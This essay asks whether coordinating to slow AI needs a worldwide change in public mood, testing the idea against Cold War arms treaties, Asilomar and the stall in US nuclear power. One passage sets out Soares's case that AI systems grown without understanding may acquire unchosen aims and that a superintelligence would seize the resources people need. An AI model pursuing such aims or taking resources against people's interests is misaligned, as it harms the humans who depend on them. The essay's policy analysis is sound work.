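# Whether Coordination on AI Risk Requires a Worldwide Shift in Public Mood

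## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many people who work on artificial intelligence think that future systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that the companies building those systems will not slow down enough voluntarily. They disagree about what it would take for the world to slow down. Coordination here means that several governments or companies limit what they do because the others do so too. Some people expect it only after a mood shift, which is a large and fairly quick change in how seriously people take the danger. Others think a few governments or companies could act first, or that ordinary rules, costs and lawsuits will slow AI without anyone planning it.

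In late 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit and the White House issued an executive order on AI. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (2023) is a written dialogue from soon afterward in which Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka, who both fear catastrophe from AI, discuss whether these moves should give them hope. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was working on smarter-than-human AI before many of today's AI companies existed. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Soares wrote that the work that could save humanity would be "much easier" once the whole planet was more or less on board, but he did not expect that to happen until no time was left.

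Habryka replied that extra years might come without any mood shift, since humanity could drag AI and chip-making into "the same molasses" as so many other things. He said chips are an outlier because they keep getting better and cheaper while much of industry gets slower and more expensive, so perhaps making AI as hard to build as everything else would be enough. His middle guess was that, without heavy regulation, artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) was about ten years off, with a 25% chance of twenty. He thought another ten years might be enough to reach a safer situation.

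Soares partly agreed. He would not be shocked if the burden of regulation accidentally caused a pause, but he thought regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration take decades, and sometimes one or two disasters, to get from requiring paperwork to making something effectively illegal. Habryka expected the new AI rules to have a real effect sooner, if they had one at all. Soares also doubted that regulation would burden the right activities. The United States regulates drugs heavily, but it regulates gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, much more lightly. Neither of them had figures, but Habryka replied that such research must still go much slower than it otherwise would, since he knew of no very large organisation doing a lot of it.

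The decades it takes to build a regulator matter more now than they did then. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a school of thought that says AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Anyone who believes this cannot wait a generation for a regulator to mature.

### What Soares wants the mood shift for

Soares's argument, read closely, gives the mood shift two roles, gaining time and helping people use it well. He had trouble picturing the world turning away from its present route to smarter-than-human AI without a change of mood somewhere. By 2023 he had also spent ten years watching people work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and he was "not terribly impressed". He expected another ten years of the same work to end the same way, but thought ten years with a global mood shift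 would accomplish much more, because more people would take up harder and stranger projects, such as enhancing human intelligence before building machines that exceed it. The approaches he thought had a chance needed three to five decades. Habryka was more hopeful here too. Because the case for worrying about AI had become much easier to make, he expected the next decade to draw in many more useful people even if the world at large stayed calm.

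Past treaties and bans are evidence about the first of these jobs, because they show whether governments have held back a technology while the public was paying no attention. They provide little evidence about the second, because a treaty can hold for fifty years without showing whether frightened societies do better research. So a person could accept every historical argument against the need for public alarm and still agree with Soares that time gained without it would be wasted.

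He was also unsure whose mood has to change: "maybe in the public, maybe among the decisionmaking elite, i dunno". If a shift among the elite is enough, the requirement is much weaker, since a few hundred officials and executives can change their minds much faster than billions of people can.

He doubted that a shock would produce either. He argued that COVID did not get the world to prepare properly for pandemics because the world was nowhere near doing so beforehand, and that a shock moves a society to a sensible arrangement only if it is almost there already. Habryka wondered whether the world might already be that close on AI, since it only has to not build something. Soares did allow that half-hearted first steps sometimes lead to more serious ones, as with the Uranium Committee, the slow American body that came before the Manhattan Project.

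Soares does not say here that coordination is impossible without a mood shift, and two years later he sounded, if anything, further from that view. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Soares thought there was little appetite for one mostly because people had not noticed the problem. He said there was plenty of precedent for countries coming together against a shared danger, such as the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He also described American politicians who were already alarmed in private but felt they could not say so. If he is right about them, part of what is missing is for politicians to feel able to speak openly, which is a smaller change than a worldwide shift in mood.

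### The strong claim and the weak one

The weak claim, which is close to what Soares wrote, is that worldwide consensus would make coordination easier and more useful. Consensus here means broad agreement that a danger is real and that somebody should act on it. The strong claim, which Soares did not write but which is easily read into his view, is that coordination requires such consensus.

In the debate over pausing AI development, Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) came fairly close to the strong claim. Belrose thought it highly unlikely that a pause would win enough international backing, so its supporters would end up either pausing with too small a coalition or not pausing at all. But that argument is about too few countries joining, and a country can join a treaty that most of its citizens have never heard of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature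 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist, but a government can have that will while its voters are focused on other issues.

The strong claim therefore needs to specify whose consensus is required. If "consensus" means agreement among the governments that sign a treaty, the claim is trivially true, since no treaty exists without the agreement of its parties. The claim is substantive only if "consensus" refers to people outside those governments, above all to publics in most of the world.

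Three relations between consensus and coordination tend to blur together. Write M for a worldwide consensus and C for effective coordination. M is necessary for C if C never happens without it, so that the probability of C given no M is zero. M is sufficient if C always follows, so that the probability of C given M is one. M is helpful if C is more likely with it than without it:

P(C given M) > P(C given no M)

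A necessary or sufficient condition is normally helpful too, but a condition can be helpful without being either, and necessary without being sufficient. Petrol is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car also needs a battery and a driver. A good road is helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient.

One clear counterexample would show that coordination does not, in general, require worldwide consensus. It would be a case in which states restrained a dangerous technology, the restraint worked, and most of the world's people had no view on it at the time. Most of the disagreement is about whether a given case meets all three conditions. A defender of the strong claim can still reply that AI is different, for example because it is more profitable than nerve gas or easier to hide than a missile silo. That is a fair reply, but it is a new and narrower claim, and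 the defender has to say which difference matters and why it would make consensus indispensable.

A counterexample shows that coordination without consensus is possible, but not how often it succeeds. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, consensus is not strictly necessary, but anyone planning for the next few years should act almost as if it were. Estimating the success rate requires counting failures as well as successes, and failures are hard to find because failed talks and treaties that were never proposed leave far fewer records than signed treaties. Six remembered agreements reached without public alarm could be six out of eight attempts or six out of two hundred. A handful of such cases, however well chosen, therefore can't establish the odds for AI.

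Habryka's "molasses" of permits, lawsuits and rising costs is friction, meaning delay that nobody coordinated worldwide. It is therefore not a counterexample to the strong claim, which could be true even if friction slowed AI by ten years. The claim would matter less, though, because the delay would have achieved some of what coordination was meant to achieve.

The public mood can also shift over the wrong concern, or over several concerns at once. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, is sceptical of the hope among American supporters of a pause that policymakers are at last "waking up". The politicians and campaigners who give them that hope worry variously about jobs, the environment, concentrated power and the political loyalties of technology executives. Such a coalition might pass a law, but it is much less clear that it would agree on one aimed at extinction. A poll that finds most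 people "worried about AI" does not distinguish worry about extinction from these other worries.

### Which danger, and why stopping alone is hard

The danger is loss of control over superintelligence, which the draft agreement defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Soares told Bateman that engineers grow modern AI systems by tuning enormous numbers of parameters to fit data, without understanding the result, so the systems can end up with aims that nobody chose. He argued that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so a system far more capable than people, and indifferent to them, would take what they need to live. Plenty of experts reject parts of this argument. But according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around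 10%, which is high enough that the question of coordination matters even to people who expect things to go well.

An AI company that sees the danger in what it is building can sincerely prefer that everyone stop, yet keep going because it doubts its competitors will. If one of two equally advanced companies stops alone, it loses customers, staff and investors, and the other builds the dangerous system anyway. If both stop, both may be better off by their own judgment.

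The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 the company released a third version, which Anthropic (2026) presented as keeping what had worked and improving the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says more bluntly that Anthropic dropped the pledge. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That explanation is what the two-company story predicts, but it does not prove that competition forced the change, since companies have their own reasons for wanting out of expensive promises.

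People disagree about how many parties have to stop together. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) sets out two plans. He prefers a global pause lasting decades, which he says would benefit from mass awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. He recalls that people in AI safety thought such a pause was unlikely until about 2023, when ChatGPT alerted the general population. His fallback, if the race goes on, is a pause among the few leading companies that care most about safety, lasting only as long as their joint lead over the rest. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him ranking the plans in that order. The fallback needs no public consensus, though it may gain only months.

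Buterin dislikes it for that narrowness. He calls the outlook behind it "small-coalition" thinking, in which a group sure of its own goodness races ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that the world does well when every group reasons this way. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes an even smaller option, in which one company could stop on its own terms, move its staff to safety work and products, and start again if nobody followed. A company that misjudged the other would then lose only so much, which would reduce the two-company problem but not remove it.

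### Development and adoption

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing development, which delays the construction of more capable systems, or slowing adoption, which delays the use of existing systems in offices, schools, hospitals and homes. The danger Soares describes comes from development. He told Bateman that a treaty against superintelligence would let people keep their chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI, and that countries that lagged behind could still catch up on all of these. The treaty would need monitoring to make sure that nobody used new chips to work towards smarter-than-human systems.

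The difference between slowing adoption and slowing development affects what counts as evidence. A school district that bans chatbots slows adoption but doesn't delay the next model. A shortage of electricity for data centres can slow development while people keep using existing models. Revenue from current products helps pay for new models, so a broad refusal to use AI could eventually slow development by cutting its funding, but someone would have to demonstrate that causal chain.

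### Four questions for every historical case

Governments, companies or scientists have held back a dangerous technology many times, and people on every side of the AI debate cite these cases. The same four questions help in assessing each one.

1. Who had to agree? The parties that matter are those whose refusal would have wrecked the arrangement. They may be two governments, a dozen manufacturers or every laboratory in a field.

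2. What did the public think beforehand? Opinion measured after a treaty proves little, because the treaty itself makes news and its supporters spend years explaining why it was needed. It also helps to know how much people cared. Most of a population may agree that a danger is real and still rank it below the price of bread.

3. How many states began? A treaty that nearly every country has joined by now may have started with a few, and the strong claim is about the start. If a small group moved first and the rest followed, then worldwide agreement was a result of the coordination.

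4. Did the restraint hold? Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sorts moratoriums on technology into those that their makers soon lifted and those that hardened into indefinite legal bans. Among the short ones he lists the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research. A short halt does show that people can stop without the world's permission. It does little for Soares, who wanted three to five decades.

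## 1945 to 1987: nuclear and biological weapons

Five Cold War arms control efforts make a good test because public attention to them varied widely: the failed 1946 plan for international control of the atomic bomb, the 1963 test ban, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1972 biological weapons convention, and the 1987 missile treaty, which followed enormous protests. The best polling is American, so it can't establish worldwide opinion. The evidence from other countries is mostly the size of protests and what governments did.

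### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Alarm about the atomic bomb was not enough to produce an international agreement in 1946, even though the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that writers on AI often contrast the world's common reaction in 1945 with today's disagreement about AI.

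American alarm was shallower than that contrast suggests. Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946, just before and after the US Navy's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. About 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter said they were worried. Most of the unworried accepted that the bomb was dangerous, but thought there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help, or that worrying was the government's job. In August 1945, Gallup had found 85% in favour of using the bomb on Japan.

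The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new UN commission of twelve countries on 14 June 1946. It built on a State Department study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. The Soviet Union had agreed to create the commission so readily that it surprised the American secretary of state, according to OSTI's *Negotiating International Control*, a US government history. The two sides then disagreed over inspection, the veto and the order of steps.

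Under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the United States would give the authority its know-how, then its plants, then its nuclear material, and only at the end its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. According to an account published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the authority would meanwhile start with a worldwide inventory of uranium, so foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted weapons banned and existing stocks destroyed, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith 1946). That would have required the United States to trust the Soviet Union first, giving up its one great advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

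Baruch also insisted that no country should use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes at the UN, would not give up that veto. It did make concessions on inspection, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes a Soviet scientific adviser complaining in October that the Soviet side seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspectors, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of the year ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Council kept the plan from going further.

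Perhaps no plan for international control of atomic weapons would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

American public opinion both helped and hindered negotiations on international control of atomic weapons. In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, Graham (1989) argues that public attitudes, together with British pressure, pushed a reluctant administration into negotiating at all. Over 70% of Americans at first supported talks on international control. But in every survey on the question between August 1945 and October 1946, at least 60% refused to share the atomic "secret" with the UN or any other country. Opposition prevailed even when a question paired sharing with something popular, such as inspection. Eberhart found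 that most of those who opposed UN control took it to mean handing the secret to foreigners. People who recognize how dangerous a weapon is may still want their own country to be the one that has it. Graham thinks the public's opposition to sharing helped turn the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals into a plan that was almost impossible to negotiate.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a more encouraging account of these years. As Hatz summarises it, the shock of the bomb and the sense of crisis after the war let serious people propose things that would normally have sounded naive. That seems right, and it counts in favour of mood shifts, but the proposals still needed Stalin's consent.

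### The test ban of 1963

The case that public pressure produced a treaty is stronger for the test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. It writes that worry about fallout created influential protest movements around the world.

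The three governments suspended testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a ban on all tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes from far away. A conference of scientists had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would need to visit the site in doubtful cases. The Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year, later treated eight to ten as enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three at most and sometimes none.

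That gap seems small for such an important matter, but Khrushchev worried about what inspectors would see on the way to the site. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that wants to hide its weakness has a reason to refuse inspection even if it has no plan to cheat.

The negotiators avoided the need for inspection visits by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Tests in the air, under water and in space could be detected from outside the country. Britain and the United States had offered a similar ban in September 1961, but the Soviet Union had rejected it (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). In July 1963 the three governments agreed on one in less than two weeks.

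The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came between the two offers. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, both leaders came out of it knowing how close they had been to nuclear war, and they discussed testing again in private letters. Both also feared other countries getting the bomb. Kennedy hoped a ban would slow or isolate China, which was close to its first test, and the Soviets worried about West Germany.

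Public opinion on nuclear testing depended on the question asked. Graham found that Americans' support for continued testing averaged 60% from 1946 to 1963, but their support for a test ban that also bound the Soviet Union averaged 67%. Only about 10 to 20% gave fallout as their reason for wanting tests to stop. When pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problems, 1 to 5% mentioned nuclear testing. In July 1961, during the moratorium, Gallup found that Americans favoured testing by two to one.

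Graham thinks that public opinion influenced the treaty at every stage, and he may be right. In his polls, the public approved of a mutual deal but seldom thought about it, which falls short of mass alarm. Kennedy seems to have learned how popular a mutual ban was only after he had settled for the limited version. Opinion had its clearest effect at the end, when polls showing strong support persuaded doubtful senators that the treaty was not worth fighting. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

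Three governments therefore started the test ban, and more than a hundred joined later. France and China refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The agreement survived their refusal because the two largest testers had stopped and fallout dropped a great deal. Graham mentions many violations in the records of underground testing, but none became a political dispute.

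The treaty also had drawbacks for those who wanted a complete test ban. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Negotiators did not finish negotiating such a ban until 1996.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

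By the mid-1960s there was much less public pressure, but the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to further controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

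Ireland's foreign minister proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. A committee of eighteen nations negotiated in earnest between 1965 and 1968, and in May 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly presented a draft treaty to the UN, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). The Soviet Union was interested in a treaty because it feared a German bomb. Germany's allies as well as its enemies shared that fear throughout the Cold War, according to a Wilson Center history.

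Smaller countries had enough influence to change the treaty's terms, though it would have meant little without the two superpowers. Hunt, in *The Birth of an International Community*, gives much of the credit for the treaty to diplomats from many countries and to Latin American leadership. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describe American efforts, only partly successful, to prevent amendments from Mexico, and Italian resentment at what looked like "second-class status".

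Before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons could take effect, 43 states had to ratify it: Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, which held the official copies, and forty others (*Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1969; IAEA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970). It entered into force on 5 March 1970. France and China, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992. Later theorists modelled how such thresholds lead countries to join.

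There is little sign that mass opinion drove any of this. The fallout protests had faded, and American activists had turned to Vietnam. Graham does not study the NPT separately, but across five decades of surveys he found that Americans' awareness of and interest in arms control negotiations were about half as high as for nuclear weapons themselves.

The restraint has mostly held. In 1963 Kennedy thought there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, counts a net increase of only four since 1968. The treaty was not the only reason, since American protection and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one. Even before the treaty was finished, a State Department analyst noticed that a country could legally come close to having a weapon, withdraw, and then build it quickly. North Korea later did something like that.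 Still, of the five cases, this one comes closest to being a clear counterexample to the strong claim.

### Biological weapons: one government goes first

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, without waiting for any other government to promise the same.

There was some public pressure, but most of it concerned other weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Congress held hearings, scientists lobbied the White House, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam brought criticism from abroad. None of this approached the scale of the fallout protests. Nixon's officials also had military reasons to give up biological weapons. Germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear weapons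 to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so they would help poorer countries more than a superpower. Giving them up was much easier because American generals didn't greatly want them.

Britain had already suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and came into force in March 1975. The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused government might have a veto.

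The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme too.

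The convention shows that governments can start to coordinate with little help from the public, but the restraint did not hold. The United States stopped its weapons programme, while the Soviet Union continued its own for about twenty years. More public alarm would probably not have prevented this, because Soviet citizens did not know about the programme and could not have voted against it if they had. Inspectors might have made a difference, although a laboratory that makes vaccines is hard to tell from one that makes weapons.

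### The freeze movement and the missile treaty of 1987

The best evidence for mass pressure comes from the 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze. That November voters approved it in eight of the nine states that put it on the ballot. In the autumn of 1983 two to three million people marched in Western Europe against new American missiles due to arrive there.

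American polls generally found 70% or more in favour of a freeze. Support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat or would end up ahead. Support for ending nuclear tests had similarly depended on the Soviets stopping too. Few voters chose candidates based on the issue. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

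The superpowers never agreed to a freeze. The American missiles reached Europe on schedule in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks about them. But in December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Together they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of breaking it.

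Historians disagree about how much the marchers contributed to the 1987 INF Treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits them with a great deal of influence on both sides. In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs, and Wittner sees this "zero option" as largely a response to the protests in Europe. Some of the officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse it. If Wittner is right, public pressure led a government to make an offer for show that was very hard to withdraw when a different Soviet leader accepted it.

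Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest made American governments more willing to negotiate. He says it threatened their chances at elections, strengthened sympathetic members of Congress and gave officials ideas they could use. This seems to me the safest argument for the movement's influence, since it does not depend on why the Soviets agreed.

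Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks at the Soviet side and credits scientists and doctors who kept in touch across the Cold War divide. Soviet scientists, among them the dissident Andrei Sakharov, had urged Gorbachev to stop making a missile treaty conditional on limits to Reagan's planned space defences, and early in 1987 he did. The influence came from a few dozen people with access to a leader who listened, which supports the idea that a change among the elite can be enough.

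Critics of these accounts point to other causes. Some credit Reagan's military build-up and NATO's decision to install the missiles despite the protests, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on the decline of the Soviet economy. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates Reagan's softer line to January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. She traces it partly to Reagan's fright the previous autumn, when he watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and a NATO exercise alarmed the Soviets. The film was partly a product of the public mood, so her explanation overlaps with Wittner's.

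Mass protest was clearly not sufficient to produce the treaty. It peaked in 1982 and 1983, just as the talks collapsed, and the treaty came four years later, when the crowds had shrunk and the Soviet leadership had changed. The European protests probably helped, since without them there might have been no zero option for Gorbachev to accept. But the mood shift was never worldwide. The Soviet government suppressed independent peace groups, yet it gave up about twice as many missiles as the United States.

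### Opinion, fear and inspection

Governments reached all four agreements without waiting for the world's publics to agree. They concluded the NPT and the biological convention with very little mass attention, while the Baruch Plan failed even though nearly every American knew about the bomb. But these events came after Hiroshima, so the leaders of 1963 and 1968 did not have to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that later technologies may not do such visible harm before governments have to act. The cases are therefore good evidence that coordination does not require a new wave of public alarm, but weaker evidence that leaders would act on a danger nobody had yet seen.

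Fear among leaders mattered in most of these cases, but it did not always lead to restraint. In 1946 Stalin was behind, and fear of the American bomb gave him a reason to build his own. After the Cuban missile crisis, when both sides could destroy each other, fear gave them a reason to talk. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a debate published by H-Diplo/ISSF, similarly argues that the superpowers cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons because they were roughly equal and both vulnerable. A government that thinks it is losing a race may respond to a frightening demonstration by speeding up.

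Governments' agreements depended on what they could verify. The 1963 test ban covered the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground tests. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted inspections of a kind Khrushchev had refused, which allowed the superpowers to abolish intermediate-range missiles that they would otherwise have had to count by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such checks, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

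This is where the comparison with AI is weakest. Hatz lists the usual objections that AI has uses throughout the economy, is largely software that is hard to detect, is developed mainly by private companies, and changes quickly. Kennedy's and Khrushchev's governments owned the bombs they agreed not to test, and no company's revenue depended on testing them in the air. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Baker, whose work is in the review, argues that inspectors could manage AI about as well as they managed nuclear weapons if they concentrated on the chips and the methods were developed in time. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Washington and Moscow took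 more than twenty years, and a crisis that nearly killed millions of people, to reach that point with nuclear weapons.

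## 1974 to 2004: civilian technologies slowed without a treaty

The Cold War treaties bound governments that owned the weapons, but universities, power companies and seed firms have also held back useful technologies without a treaty requiring it. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, American power companies almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors in 1975, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from about 1998 to 2004. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists all three among the valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed, and guesses that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". If that is right, AI might also slow down without a worldwide mood shift or even a plan.

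### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

By 1973 biologists could take DNA from almost any organism and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a gene that made it resist antibiotics, produce a poison or cause cancer. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One put new antibiotic-resistance or toxin genes into bacteria, and the other put in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

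In February 1975 the organisers held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, counts 153 participants, including 16 journalists and four lawyers. The rest were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists. They concluded, over some loud objections, that the research should resume under strict safety rules. The full halt had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces to the meeting.

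A small profession could do this because most of the people able to run the experiments knew one another, and several of the field's leaders had signed the letter. The NIH paid for much of the American work, so a laboratory that ignored its guidelines risked losing its grants. Waiting also meant giving up little, since nobody was yet selling anything made by gene splicing. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension from the start between safety worries and commercial hopes, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause.

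Thirty years later Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the model would work for newer disputes over issues such as GM food and embryo research. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. The newer disputes involved economic self-interest and clashing moral values, and he expected a similar conference on them to be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

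The feared harms did not appear, so the biologists never had to choose between accepting a lasting danger and giving up a large industry. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented hazard to public health.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The stall in nuclear power was much larger and nobody organised it. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a US government study, gives the number of reactors that American power companies ordered and cancelled each year:

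| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders had collapsed four years before the accident often blamed for the slowdown, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Of these 100 cancellations, 52 came before 1979. Over the longer period from 1960 to 2010, 40% of cancellations came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an official history, says that a "de facto national moratorium" on buying reactors already existed when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977.

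The companies that cancelled the 100 reactors often gave the Energy Information Administration more than one reason per reactor. They cited lower forecasts of electricity demand for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing regulations for 38, cheaper alternatives for 18 and a state's refusal to certify the plant for six. They never cited regulation as the only reason. According to the study, these counts are a poor measure of how much each cause mattered, and companies may not have given their real reasons.

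The slowdown began with falling demand. Until 1972 the industry expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. The 1973 oil embargo raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and by the early 1980s forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%, depending on the region. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report, according to which power companies deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because their finances were worsening and they expected lower demand.

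Licensing got slower over the same years. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that regulators had to consider a reactor's wider effects on the environment. Safety standards multiplied as engineers learned from running bigger reactors, and builders sometimes had to alter half-finished plants. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs before interest rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to as much as $11,000.

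Construction delays and high interest rates each made the other more costly. Power companies with good credit paid 4.7% on new bonds in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980. An unpaid debt doubles in about fifteen years at the first rate and in about five and a half at the second. A rule that added three years to construction could therefore appear in a company's accounts as a financing problem, so nobody can neatly divide the blame between regulators and bankers. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers suggestive evidence that local politics mattered too. In American states with more pro-environmental politics, nuclear plants cost more to build, but coal plants did not.

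The Three Mile Island accident then made the nuclear industry's problems worse. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. Companies abandoned plants after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

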